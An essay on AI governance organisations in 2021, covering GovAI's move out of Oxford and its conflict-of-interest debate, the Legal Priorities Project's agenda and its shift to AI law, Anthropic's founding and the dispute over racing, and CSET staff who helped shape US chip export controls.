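# AI governance organisations in 2021: GovAI's independence, new organisations and hires into the Biden administration

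## The field at the start of 2021 and GovAI's departure from Oxford

AI governance is the study and practice of the rules, institutions and norms that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. In 2021 most people in the field worked on software already on the market, such as facial recognition or programs that sort job applications. A much smaller group asked what governments and companies should do about AI systems far more capable than any that then existed. This smaller group reorganised during the year. Its main academic centre, GovAI, left Oxford University. Former staff of OpenAI, the San Francisco AI company, announced a new company, Anthropic, and a group of legal scholars published a research agenda about the far future. Staff of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington, took jobs in the Biden administration,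 while researchers in Britain tried to influence British and European policy.

The academic centre was the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). By its own count, GovAI ended 2020 with nine core researchers and 21 affiliates and collaborators. Many of the affiliates were employed by OpenAI, CSET or DeepMind, the London AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Cambridge had a Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). A list of organisations makes the field look bigger than it was, because the same people appear under more than one of them.

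Many of these people had some tie to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Part of the movement had taken up longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Longtermism leads easily to an interest in AI governance, because if AI could change the world as much as industrialisation did, or end it, the rules around it would matter to a great many future people, and in 2021 hardly anyone had a job thinking about those rules.

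The money came from few sources. The largest funder was Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which mainly spends the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype, gave through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The Center for Emerging Risk Research was a smaller funder. Some of the funding was indirect. In July 2021 the EA Newsletter reported that Tallinn's fund was recommending about $1.1 million for a Berkeley charity to support its collaborations with FHI, GovAI, CSER and a group at Stanford.

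### The break with Oxford

GovAI grew out of the Global Politics of AI Research Group, which the political scientist Allan Dafoe started at Yale in 2016. An Oxford programme followed in 2017 and became GovAI in 2018. On its website, GovAI now dates its founding to the Yale group, but in 2021 it gave the date as 2018.

Then DeepMind offered Dafoe a senior job. Oxford told GovAI that he could not hold both posts, and GovAI's status as a university research centre depended on such a dual appointment. Markus Anderljung gave this account in *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*, GovAI's announcement on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. Anderljung, who was helping to set up the new organisation, wrote that GovAI had opted to become an independent nonprofit "in response to these constraints".

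The announcement also gave reasons why the change might be welcome. GovAI had already considered setting up a nonprofit, mostly because it expected far less administrative overhead outside the university. Most of its members already worked at other universities, companies and think tanks, so the Oxford affiliation no longer described the group very well.

GovAI's website now gives a shorter account, in which GovAI left the university "in order to become" an independent nonprofit. This makes the departure sound planned, when it was a response to Oxford's refusal. The 2021 account is better evidence because GovAI wrote it at the time and it is less flattering. But both accounts contain some truth. Oxford's refusal explains why GovAI left when it did, while the overhead and scattered membership explain why nobody seems to have fought very hard to stay.

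The announcement appears to date from June 2021. The EA Forum wiki entry *Centre for the Governance of AI* gives that month, which fits with the July newsletter that carried the news. The entry also says GovAI became independent in June, but this is too early, because at the time of the announcement GovAI had a placeholder website and was still forming a board and looking for money. GovAI relaunched on 28 October 2021, and a post on the EA Forum followed the next day.

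### What "independent" meant

The relaunched GovAI was independent of Oxford University but at first kept its ties to FHI. Its office remained in Oxford, in the same building as FHI. Its acting director, Ben Garfinkel, had been a founding member of the Yale group and was still a research fellow at FHI, where he headed the AI governance team. Dafoe became president, advising the organisation and working on research projects with its staff.

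After leaving Oxford, GovAI was legally hosted by the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity central to the effective altruism movement. The Centre became its fiscal sponsor, which meant that it received money and employed staff for GovAI, which did not have full legal independence. GovAI called the arrangement temporary. It lasted until 2024, by which time the sponsor was called Effective Ventures. According to GovAI's published conflict-of-interest policy, the sponsor's trustees had authority over it until then. GovAI promised to follow the recommendations of its own advisory board, but they were not binding.

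The advisory board had five members:

- Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy
- Allan Dafoe
- Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur
- Toby Ord, a philosopher at FHI
- Helen Toner of CSET

McCauley and Toner also sat on OpenAI's board at the time. Three of GovAI's five advisers therefore held formal positions at a leading AI developer, and a fourth worked for GovAI's largest donor. It would have been hard to find five well-informed people without such ties in a field this small, and OpenAI's board governed a nonprofit and had no duty to enrich shareholders. Still, a reader who saw only "entrepreneur" and "think tank" in the list of advisers would have missed important ties.

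GovAI reported in its 2021 annual review that it had raised $3.8 million for the coming years. It thanked Open Philanthropy, Tallinn, the Long-Term Future Fund (a grant-making fund within effective altruism), the Center for Emerging Risk Research and one anonymous donor. Its list of funders a year earlier had included the European Research Council, a public body, but the 2021 list includes no public funders.

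Open Philanthropy recommended a grant to GovAI of $2,537,600 over two years, paid through the Centre for Effective Altruism. The grant page is undated. If the whole sum counted towards the $3.8 million, it made up two thirds of it. That is at least roughly consistent with the forum's wiki entry, which lists nearly $3 million in total from Open Philanthropy by July 2022 and a little over $600,000 from Tallinn's fund. Leaving the university made GovAI freer to raise money but also more dependent on Open Philanthropy, which GovAI has said provided most of its early funding.

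### The objection about DeepMind

Under the June plan, Dafoe would stay on as co-leader of GovAI while working at DeepMind. A commenter on the EA Forum, ofer, objected in the replies. The commenter argued that regulation of AI companies can move Alphabet's share price, so an organisation that a DeepMind employee co-leads has "a severe conflict of interest" in anything it does, or avoids doing, about such regulation. GovAI's research agenda included the question of which legal and other tools a state could use to exert control over AI companies. The commenter quoted this item and asked how Dafoe's new job would affect that part of the work.

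The commenter also originally claimed that Alphabet is legally obliged to maximise its share price. In January 2022 they withdrew this claim as somewhere between inaccurate and wrong, but said their main point stood. It does, because a senior employee has reasons to avoid harming their employer whatever company law requires.

Replying in the same thread on GovAI's announcement, Anderljung accepted that the problem needed managing and said that GovAI had not yet decided how. He said it would continue its research on regulation. Most of its policy work so far had been cautious, he wrote, and had seldom taken a view on whether there should be more or less regulation. He listed some likely safeguards. Neither industry, policy nor academia would have a majority on the board. Dafoe would share the leadership with others. People with a clear conflict of interest would recuse themselves, for example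 if GovAI published a ranking of how responsibly AI labs behaved. Most of GovAI's collaborators would have other employers anyway, so they would not answer closely to its leadership.

By the time of the relaunch GovAI had gone further than this. The co-leadership had ended, and Garfinkel, who had no job at DeepMind, now made the final decisions. GovAI did not say whether the objection had influenced this change. It also published a policy requiring staff and affiliates with a moderate or strong conflict of interest to recuse themselves from the decision, and those with a strong one to keep their opinions on it to themselves as well. GovAI wrote that it did not "currently" accept funding from private companies, and later changed "private companies" to "for-profit organisations". The commenter welcomed the funding policy and asked for a permanent ban, arguing that the prospect of a company's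 money can bias judgement years before any arrives.

Moving Dafoe out of the chain of command was a substantial concession, and it dealt with the simplest form of the worry. The rest of the policy is weaker than it looks, because recusal suits individual decisions with an obvious interested party, like the imagined ranking of labs. The commenter had also asked about the things GovAI might avoid doing, and recusal can't address papers that no one proposes. A research centre's agenda develops through years of conversation, and Dafoe, a widely respected founder who also chaired the advisory board, would influence it whether or not he left the room for a vote.

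The funding rule excludes companies but not donors who own parts of companies. The Center for Emerging Risk Research, one of GovAI's funders, invested in Anthropic in 2021, and so did Tallinn. Outsiders also could not check whether the anonymous donor had ties to the AI industry. When the commenter asked, GovAI answered that the donor was a not-for-profit organisation with funding from outside the industry.

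The later publication lists give some evidence that the fear did not come true, at least in its crude form. In 2024, the year Dafoe left the board, GovAI's researchers published *From Principles to Rules*, a paper on how to regulate the developers of the most advanced AI. In 2025 they criticised company policies that allow a developer to relax its safeguards once a competitor has released a comparable model. The regulation of AI companies was plainly not off limits. Publication lists cannot show whether the same researchers would have been harsher, or started sooner, if the founder had had a different employer.

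### Research during the move

GovAI kept publishing throughout. Its largest empirical project of the year was a survey of 524 researchers who had published at the top machine learning conferences. Baobao Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues asked them about the ethics and governance of AI and compared the answers with a 2016 survey of researchers in the field and a 2018 survey of the American public. The respondents put a lot of trust in international and scientific organisations to steer AI in the public interest, and little in national militaries. A second paper used a sample of the same size to study where AI researchers want to live and work, which matters for immigration policy. Governments can learn from such surveys what the people who build AI would accept, but the surveys are weaker evidence about what would work. Researchers who publish at two or three academic conferences are also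 only part of the workforce.

Waqar Zaidi and Dafoe studied the Baruch Plan, the United States' 1946 proposal to hand control of nuclear technology to an international authority. They followed the negotiations and the politics around them from 1944 to 1951, looking for lessons about other powerful technologies. They found that radical schemes for international control can win broad support when a technology threatens everyone's existence, but that this support can be shallow and cynical. The finding was useful to people who hoped for an international agreement on AI, because it suggested that early enthusiasm is poor evidence of commitment. The study covers a single plan that failed, so it can show how such an attempt goes wrong but not what a successful one needs.

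*AI Policy Levers* came closest to the subject of the forum dispute. Sophie-Charlotte Fischer, Jade Leung and colleagues reviewed the tools the American government already has for influencing AI research and deployment. They described each tool's legal basis and past use, then judged how plausibly the government could apply it to AI. GovAI dates the report to October 2021, the month of the relaunch, but Anderljung had already linked to a copy on FHI's website in his reply to the objection. The report therefore comes from GovAI's time at Oxford and doesn't show what GovAI would publish after leaving.

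Garfinkel's pick from the list was *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a paper from the end of 2020 about building AI systems that can cooperate with people and one another. It led to a new $15 million foundation for research on the subject. Six of the paper's eight authors worked at DeepMind. GovAI was close to the company before Dafoe took a job there, so the forum objection seems to have been late rather than wrong.

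GovAI staff also helped to write the AI chapter of *Future Proof*, a report on Britain's preparedness for extreme risks.

### After 2021

The legal separation took three years. GovAI reported that in 2024 it left Effective Ventures and set up its own charity in the United States, with a British subsidiary. The advisory board became a board of directors with real authority. Dafoe and Cotra stepped down, and the board invited the political scientist Jeffrey Ding and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge to join. GovAI spent $6.07 million that year and ended it with 30 full-time staff.

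It then nearly doubled its spending. Its annual report for 2025 (GovAI, 2026) lists expenses of $11.9 million and a full-time staff of 40, including visitors. Its British office moved from Oxford to King's Cross in London in April 2025 to be nearer to policymakers. Applications for its three-month fellowships rose from 9,700 in 2024 to 18,000 in 2025. The main institutional funders were still Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, now with Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, and some small donors. In 2024 GovAI had aimed to rely less on a few donors, and the 2025 list suggests slow progress.

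In 2026 GovAI also has an office in Washington. Garfinkel is executive director, John Halstead directs research, and Anderljung is principal researcher, according to GovAI's *Team*. Dafoe remains an affiliate and is Director of Frontier Safety and Governance at Google DeepMind.

Oxford closed FHI on 16 April 2024. In its closing statement, the institute blamed a long deterioration in its relations with the Faculty of Philosophy, its administrative home. The faculty had not let it raise money or hire since 2020, and at the end of 2023 decided not to renew the remaining contracts.

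Garfinkel wrote at the end of 2021 that leaving Oxford had given GovAI more flexibility in hiring and fundraising, the two things FHI could not do. If GovAI had stayed inside FHI on the same terms, it could hardly have grown from nine core researchers to a staff of 40, and it would very probably have lost its home when FHI closed in 2024.

The stronger claim, that GovAI would have closed if it had stayed at Oxford, is much harder to support. GovAI's announcement gave Dafoe's appointment as the reason for leaving and did not mention a freeze, so it offers no sign that anyone foresaw FHI's closure. GovAI's departure also drew on FHI's own people, which cannot have helped FHI. If GovAI had stayed, it could have looked for another department once the trouble became obvious. Oxford continued to work on AI governance, and by 2024 Toby Ord was a senior researcher at its Oxford Martin AI Governance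 Initiative.

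## Two new organisations: the Legal Priorities Project and Anthropic

While GovAI was moving out of Oxford, two younger groups had different ideas about what the field lacked. The founders of the Legal Priorities Project (LPP) thought it needed more legal scholarship. Hardly any lawyers were studying catastrophic risks or the far future, and a good list of questions might draw some in. The founders of Anthropic thought that people who worried about advanced AI should build it themselves. This was far more expensive, and Anthropic's first big funding round came to over a hundred times what LPP spent in 2022.

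### Ranking legal questions

The idea for the Legal Priorities Project came from an effective altruism group at Harvard Law School in autumn 2018. Jonas Schuett (who now uses the name Jonas Freund) announced the project on the EA Forum on 30 August 2020. The four founders were Schuett, then at Goethe University Frankfurt; Christoph Winter, who led the project and taught law at ITAM, a university in Mexico City; Eric Martínez, who was at MIT; and Cullen O'Keefe, who worked with both OpenAI and GovAI.

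By the time of the announcement, the Legal Priorities Project had received two rounds of funding from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, on the advice of Effective Giving, which helps large donors decide where to give. It was also considering founding a centre at a leading law school within two years. It stayed independent instead, which may have been fortunate given how GovAI's arrangement with Oxford ended.

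In January 2021 Winter, Schuett and colleagues published LPP's research agenda. They argued that legal scholars should work out which of the world's problems most need legal research, and that hardly anyone was doing this. LPP looked for problems that had high stakes, few people working on them and a realistic chance of progress. When a forum reader asked about nuclear war, LPP replied that it was considering the subject, but that nuclear war might be less neglected than the other problems.

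In Hear This Idea's podcast interview *Christoph Winter on the Legal Priorities Project* (2021), Winter pointed out that scholars could rank by values other than longtermism, as long as they were explicit about their assumptions. This is a fair defence of the method, but LPP's own list leaned heavily on longtermism. A scholar who gives little weight to people living centuries from now would be unlikely to pick space law over legal aid.

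LPP divided its work into "meta-level" and "object-level" research, according to a description reproduced on beSpacific, a blog for legal researchers. Meta-level research is about which problems legal scholars should take up. It includes questions such as whether to try to influence judges or government departments. Object-level research is the legal work on the problems themselves, such as determining whether criminal law already punishes a laboratory for risking a global pandemic.

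The agenda had four focus areas:

- **Artificial intelligence**, including whether European rules would spread to other countries and whether governments could restrict dangerous knowledge without violating constitutional rights
- **Synthetic biology**, including what laboratories could learn from accident reporting in aviation
- **Institutional design**, including how institutions could protect future people and other sentient beings
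- **Meta-research**, including when to use national or international law

It also covered two areas for later work. The first was space governance, including who should own resources found beyond Earth and how to prevent an arms race there. The second was animal law, where LPP thought that animal lawyers and longtermists were wrong to ignore each other. The ranking was not fully settled. Five months earlier the list had included extreme climate change and left out meta-research, and LPP returned to climate for a new chapter in 2022.

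For LPP, Martínez and Winter also asked law professors to rate how much the law protects people living at different times and how much it should. For people living more than 100 years from now, the professors rated current protection at roughly a third of the level they wanted. Winter said this gap was larger than for any other group in the survey, including animals and foreigners.

The professors' views on remedies are harder to use because they rated environmental law as better able to protect future generations than law as a whole, which makes little sense when environmental law is part of law. Winter and Martínez suspected a common reasoning error in which a specific claim seems more likely than the general one that contains it. Legal protections can also go unimplemented. In the interview, Winter cited a study by two LPP researchers who found that Nigeria and South Sudan had put funds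 for future generations in their constitutions but never created them.

### How to define AI in a law

One of the agenda's AI questions was how lawmakers should define the scope of AI safety regulation. Schuett had started working on this question before LPP's launch, in *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019), and he revised the paper at LPP after the European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021. He argued that lawmakers should not use the term "AI" to decide what a regulation covers.

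Schuett set out six tests for a legal definition, drawn from European and American legal principles and good drafting practice. A definition should exclude things that don't need regulation, include those that do, and be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible enough to survive technical change. He then compared existing definitions of AI with three other ways to set a law's scope: by the technique used to build a system, its application or its capabilities.

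| Does the definition pass? | "AI" | Technique | Application | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out what needs no regulation | No | No | Yes | No |
| Includes what needs regulation | No | No | No | No |
| Precise | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Understandable | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Practicable | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Flexible | Yes | Unknown | Debatable | Yes |

Definitions of AI are both too broad and too narrow. They include programs that play board games, which nobody needs to regulate. But a law that defines AI as a system that achieves its goals might exclude a self-driving car that cannot reliably spot pedestrians, because the car doesn't achieve its goals.

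No single column passes every test, so Schuett recommended combining them. For example, a law could cover police use of facial recognition (an application) when it relies on supervised learning (a technique in which software learns from labelled examples). He thought the Commission was already doing something like this. He considered its definition of AI an "empty shell" because the substance was in two annexes, one listing techniques and the other high-risk uses. He suggested that the Commission add capabilities and distinguish between techniques, since a recruiting tool that uses simple statistics is less risky than one based on supervised learning.

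The paper is less convincing on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Such a system has no particular application, and in 2021 nobody knew which technique would produce it. Schuett therefore proposed regulating capabilities that could lead to it, such as recursive self-improvement, which he defined as "an agent's ability to iteratively improve its own performance". This definition covers almost any program that learns, including the game-playing programs that his first test is meant to exclude. The method worked best on software already in use, but LPP was mainly interested in systems that did not yet exist.

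Winter suggested a different approach in the podcast interview. He often had the impression that people proposed new AI rules without checking what existing law already required. In some legal systems, a person who burns down an empty house can be guilty of endangerment because someone might have been inside. Winter thought that developing very powerful AI without adequate precautions might already meet a similar test. He was also drawn to the courts because future people cannot vote and most longtermists already focused on legislatures, though he said he was unsure.

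### From legal priorities to AI law

The Legal Priorities Project was still small two years later. In its review of 2022, it reported spending about $1.1 million and having a core team equivalent to 6.1 full-time staff, 3.6 of them researchers. Journals and book editors accepted seven of its papers. It had trouble finding senior people, and hired one of the 79 applicants for its research posts. Two of its five directors worked at OpenAI and a third at GovAI.

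By the end of 2022, LPP had applied for 14 grants. Donors had funded ten in full and three in part, and one application was pending. That success rate is high by academic standards, but it may reflect the donors as much as the applications. LPP acknowledged that it had relied mainly on large grantmakers within effective altruism.

In the same review, LPP said it would concentrate more on AI and on American law. It now expected transformative AI sooner, most likely from an American company, and ChatGPT had made lawmakers take the subject seriously. LPP also cited the November 2022 collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange founded by the major effective altruist donor Sam Bankman-Fried, after which it found lawyers and policymakers less receptive to longtermism.

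LPP eventually dropped its other subjects and became the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). LawAI's *Practical legal analysis for AI policy* attributes the change to the importance of AI and the shortage of rigorous legal research on it. The 2022 review suggests that reputation mattered too, though choosing one subject was also consistent with the project's purpose of ranking problems.

LawAI is now much larger. According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), it spent $5.1 million in 2025, and its staff grew from 20 to 28. Applications for its research fellowships rose from 638 to 6,089. Two former LawAI scholars joined the European AI Office that year, and Winter advised the office on the safety and security chapter of its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Winter's advice is the most direct influence on policy that LawAI can point to, though it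 may not have determined what the chapter contains.

LawAI advised congressional staff on a proposal to stop American states from regulating AI. It argued that the proposal might break the Byrd Rule, which limits what senators can put in certain budget bills. The Senate removed the proposal in July 2025 by voting for an amendment, so the Byrd Rule argument did not decide the outcome, though it may have helped the proposal's opponents.

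LawAI has also promoted "law-following AI". In 2025, O'Keefe and three co-authors proposed that developers design AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) to refuse illegal actions, even when those actions would benefit the user. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), an outside analysis, sets out the legal basis. Human employees who break the law for an employer remain responsible, which makes it harder for employers to profit by delegating crimes. Without a similar duty for AI agents, a company could get software to do what its staff would refuse.

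Winter made a democratic case for the idea at the European Parliament, arguing that laws come from public decisions, whereas an AI company chooses its system's values by itself. But legislators wrote those laws for people, and *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), which LawAI lists among its publications, warns that an act that is harmless when a person does it can be harmful when AI systems do it at superhuman speed or scale. Many offences also depend on intent, and it is unclear how that applies to a machine.

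In 2026 LawAI began publishing a legal commentary on the EU's rules for general-purpose AI. It also adopted "radical optionality" as its theme, meaning policies that keep governments' choices open while the course of AI is uncertain. LawAI's *Research* page lists a February commentary on what the American president can and can't do to Anthropic under the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over private industry.

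### The departures from OpenAI

On 29 December 2020 OpenAI (2020) announced that Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, was leaving. He and "a handful of OpenAI colleagues" were planning a new project, and they had told OpenAI it would probably involve less product development and more research. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he looked forward to working with them for years to come.

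Sources differ on how many people left because they count different groups. Seven is the number of founders, who were Amodei, his sister Daniela and five others (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (AI Business, 2021) counted the former OpenAI staff publicly listed at Anthropic in June 2021, who were the Amodeis and nine colleagues, some of them founders. Eleven is a minimum, since the list leaves out Chris Olah, a founder who left OpenAI at about the same time.

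Anthropic (2021) announced on 28 May 2021 that it had raised $124 million in its first large investment round. Jaan Tallinn led the round, and the other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, James McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research. Tallinn, Moskovitz and the Center also helped to fund GovAI, but they stood to profit from their investment in Anthropic.

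Anthropic said it would make large AI models more reliable, develop tools for understanding how they work internally, and build human feedback into their development and use. Dario Amodei said the company wanted to build "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems" and then deploy them. It expected to "concentrate on research in the immediate term".

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. AI Business pointed out that Delaware, where Anthropic first registered, requires such a company to report to its stockholders on that purpose every two years, but that nobody audits the reports.

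The founders' early explanations for leaving OpenAI were friendly. In Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023), Dario Amodei said that his group had believed two things more strongly than most people there: that models would keep improving with more computing power, and that "you needed something in addition to just scaling the models up", namely alignment or safety. He said they also trusted one another and wanted to work together. In a March 2022 interview excerpted in Matuschak's online notes, *Anthropic AI*, Daniela Amodei called the company a "focused kind of research bet".

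Later accounts are harsher. Fortune has reported that the founders worried about OpenAI putting commercial products before safety. According to the AI news site The Decoder, Amodei has said he left because he no longer trusted the leadership's sincerity. A Wall Street Journal investigation, which To Vima republished, drew on interviews with people at both companies and traced the tension back to 2016. In The Decoder's summary of the reporting, Amodei tried to limit OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman's influence over the language models and repeatedly felt sidelined.

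These accounts could all be true. The early statements came from people who had reasons to part politely, and the later ones from direct competitors. But OpenAI's announcement itself contains a trace of the disagreement over products. Mira Murati, whom OpenAI was promoting to oversee research and products, said that using models in products allowed the company to "gain experience with safe deployment". OpenAI thus had a safety argument for selling AI when the people leaving planned to sell less of it.

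### Does a safety company speed up the race?

Some people in effective altruism and AI safety object that Anthropic increases the danger from AI. When one company releases a stronger model, its competitors have a reason to release theirs sooner and test them less. A company with a reputation for safety can also attract researchers and investors who might otherwise have stayed out of the race. The founders' history supports the worry. Several of them cared about safety while they worked on GPT-3, and OpenAI launched its first commercial product soon after introducing the model.

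The founders replied that safety research needs large models. When Anthropic raised another $580 million in 2022, Dario Amodei said that both capabilities and safety problems can emerge unpredictably as models grow. Researchers cannot study a problem in a small model if only large ones have it. Constitutional AI, one of Anthropic's main safety methods, also needs a model capable enough to judge answers. The model answers a question, a copy of it checks the answer against a list of written principles, and Anthropic uses the criticism to train the model.

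The reply covers only part of the research. In the same 2022 announcement, Anthropic reported progress in reverse-engineering small language models, which did not require frontier models. A company can also study a large model without selling it, but developing one costs more than sympathetic donors could have paid. Bankman-Fried led the 2022 funding round, and by September 2023 Anthropic was raising billions from companies including Amazon and Google. If the founders were right that safety research needs the largest models, they had also committed themselves to the commercial competition that worried them at OpenAI.

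Safety work also turned out to be good for sales. Amodei told Fortune that businesses value "trust and reliability". That gives Anthropic a commercial reason to keep doing the research, but also means the research helps pay for more powerful models.

Anthropic concentrated on research at first. It trained an early version of Claude, its AI model, in spring 2022 and, by its own account, used it for safety research before releasing it to the public in March 2023. By then OpenAI had already set off a rush with ChatGPT. The delay is real evidence of restraint, and makes it hard to blame Anthropic for starting the chatbot race.

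It is much harder now to say that Anthropic isn't speeding up the race. In June 2026 a Stanford Graduate School of Business podcast introduced it as a leading frontier AI company. Fortune reported the same month that Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were competing to lead its and OpenAI's public offerings. The 2021 promise covered only "the immediate term", so a public offering does not break it. But new shareholders will expect growth, and for Anthropic that means selling more capable models, which is what the objectors feared.

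## Staff of Georgetown's CSET join the Biden administration

Jason Matheny founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown in 2019. It aimed to influence AI policy by writing papers for officials and training people who might become officials. In 2021, Matheny and several colleagues were working on AI and computer chips in the White House.

### A think tank with one main donor

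Matheny had run IARPA, the research organisation of the American intelligence agencies. In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million over five years to launch CSET, according to its grant page, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. The think tank would give policymakers technical analysis of emerging technologies, starting with AI. Its founding team included a former CIA analyst of Chinese science and Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy and later joined GovAI's advisory board.

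One of the goals on the grant page was to prepare CSET's staff and students "for key roles within the policy community", so appointments like those of 2021 were part of the plan from the beginning.

Open Philanthropy also wrote on the page that it worried national security officials cared too much about technological superiority, which does nothing to prevent accidents and can feed an arms race. It added that it would need to reconsider its support if Matheny left. He left in March 2021, but in August Open Philanthropy recommended another $38.9 million. Including a smaller grant that January, its total came to nearly $102 million.

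CSET's other funders gave much less. The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper, named the Hewlett Foundation and a network of universities. One later Hewlett grant, in October 2024, was for $275,000, according to the Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University*.

### The appointments

Tarun Chhabra, a senior fellow at CSET since 2019, joined the National Security Council in early 2021 as senior director for technology and national security. The council coordinates foreign and defence policy for the president. CSET described his job as assessing America's competitive position in emerging technology. *Implementing the Biden Administration's China Strategy* (Chivvis and Hsia, 2026) calls him a key player on export controls, the rules on what companies may sell abroad.

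Matheny followed in March. CSET announced his appointment on the 8th, as reported in Nextgov's *Biden’s Latest Tech Appointments* (2021), and he received three titles at once:

- Deputy director for national security at the White House's science office, the Office of Science and Technology Policy
- Deputy assistant to the president for technology and national security
- Coordinator for the same subjects at the National Security Council

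Together, these roles let him oversee technology policy in both foreign and domestic affairs. But neither he nor Chhabra could restrict exports, a power that belonged to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. The council's staff could draft a plan and try to get the departments to agree to it.

Matheny then hired Ben Buchanan, who directed CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity. Buchanan joined under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets federal agencies borrow experts from universities and other organisations. Georgetown kept paying his salary and the government reimbursed the university every month, according to documents described in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Buchanan was a director for technology and national security at the council and later became the White House special adviser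 for AI.

Saif Khan, who wrote many of CSET's papers on semiconductors, also became a director for technology and national security at the council. ARLIS, a research laboratory at the University of Maryland, lists him as a visiting professor during that time. In the ChinaTalk interview *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, Buchanan named Khan among the small group that arrived in 2021. Khan later advised the commerce secretary on AI.

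Chhabra and Matheny could have been hired without CSET. Chhabra had already served on President Obama's National Security Council and knew many of Biden's foreign policy staff, according to ICAS's *Biden Administration International Affairs Personnel Tracker*. Matheny had held a senior intelligence post. Khan is a better example of CSET's influence, because he had spent about a decade as an intellectual property lawyer before he went there.

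### From chip papers to export controls

Advanced AI needs advanced chips, and the factories that make them need machines that only a few countries produce. In *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, Khan and Flynn (2020) argued that China's expensive new chip factories could succeed only if the United States, Japan and the Netherlands kept selling it equipment. If those countries refused, China would have to keep importing its best chips.

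Khan turned this into a detailed plan in January 2021. *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* proposed that the United States and its allies refuse most export licences for the most advanced chipmaking equipment, including the lithography machines that print circuits with light. It also proposed restricting certain materials and software. Because China would then depend on imported chips, democracies could deny them to its military or to surveillance projects. Otherwise, Khan recommended that they "broadly permit chip exports to China for peaceful, commercial uses".

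The next steps happened inside the government. Chivvis and Hsia reconstructed them from interviews with 33 former officials:

- **Summer 2021:** The council's technology staff settled on their approach in an internal strategy paper, which a committee of senior officials approved.
- **Late 2021:** They had a first plan for the controls.
- **August 2022:** The government privately told the chip designer Nvidia that it was restricting exports of its A100 and H100 chips to China and Russia.
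- **7 October 2022:** The Commerce Department announced controls on advanced chips, the means to manufacture them, and supercomputers.

Most of the delay came from a dispute between departments. The Treasury thought China would catch up anyway, and that the United States would have more leverage if Chinese AI ran on American technology. It also argued that a ban would only encourage China to build its own chip industry. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo leaned the same way, although her department would have to issue the rules. Nvidia and other chipmakers lobbied hard against the rules. The council's staff replied that China was already trying to replace American suppliers, and Biden sided with the staff.

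The October rules' restrictions on equipment resembled those in Khan's paper, but their restrictions on chips went much further. Khan had wanted ordinary Chinese companies to keep buying chips, but the rules blocked sales of high-end AI chips to commercial customers too. The Treasury was closer to Khan's paper on this point than his colleagues at the council were. Khan had also advised against acting alone where other countries could supply the same goods. Time pointed out that the United States did act alone at first and had to bring in its allies later.

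The council's staff had a reason for going further. In 2020 Dario Amodei and colleagues, then at OpenAI, published a paper on "scaling laws", which describe how AI models improve predictably with more computing power. Buchanan called it probably the strongest technical signal of that year. If computing power decides who has the best AI, it matters less whether a chip's buyer is an army or a shopping website, because the military can use the resulting model. Chhabra made this argument in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, saying it was safe to assume China's security services would use any such technology.

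Buchanan said that officials had publicly justified the controls by pointing to uses such as nuclear weapons and codebreaking, and that all of this was true. But Chhabra acknowledged that language models had been a big focus, and that weapons modelling did not use enough chips for the controls to affect it much. Officials had chosen the explanation that people in 2022 would find easiest to understand.

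The controls also changed the goal of American policy. Earlier administrations had tried to keep China a couple of generations behind, but in September 2022 Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies. This is very close to the attitude that Open Philanthropy had hoped CSET would moderate.

### How much was CSET's doing?

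It is well documented that Khan and Buchanan wrote about the importance of chips before 2021 and then worked on the controls in government. The claim that the controls would not have happened without CSET is an inference. Much of the evidence comes from the participants, who have good reason to remember being right early. Chivvis and Hsia acknowledge this problem with their own interviews.

The National Security Commission on AI, an independent body reporting to Congress, also contributed to the export restrictions. It studied the same weak points in China's supply chain. Matheny was one of its commissioners, and its research director, Chris McGuire, joined the council's technology staff and helped choose which exports to restrict. The commission and CSET overlapped so much that their contributions are hard to separate.

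The first Trump administration had already put the Chinese telecoms company Huawei on an export blacklist. Chhabra said that its actions against Huawei and another company, ZTE, were the opening shot. Thomas Krueger worked on export controls at the council under both presidents, from 2020 to 2022, according to Just Security's *Thomas Krueger*. The Pentagon wanted controls because it feared that China's military was catching up. Their timing was partly due to an unrelated crisis, China's angry response to House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022. One official told Chivvis and Hsia that this "enabled us to pull the trigger".

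The US would probably have imposed some new restrictions on Chinese technology without CSET. CSET most plausibly contributed a worked-out list of things to restrict, and people who cared about computing power before most of Washington did. The controls came out the month before ChatGPT. If the government had waited until ChatGPT's release to be persuaded, its departments would have started their year of arguments much later.

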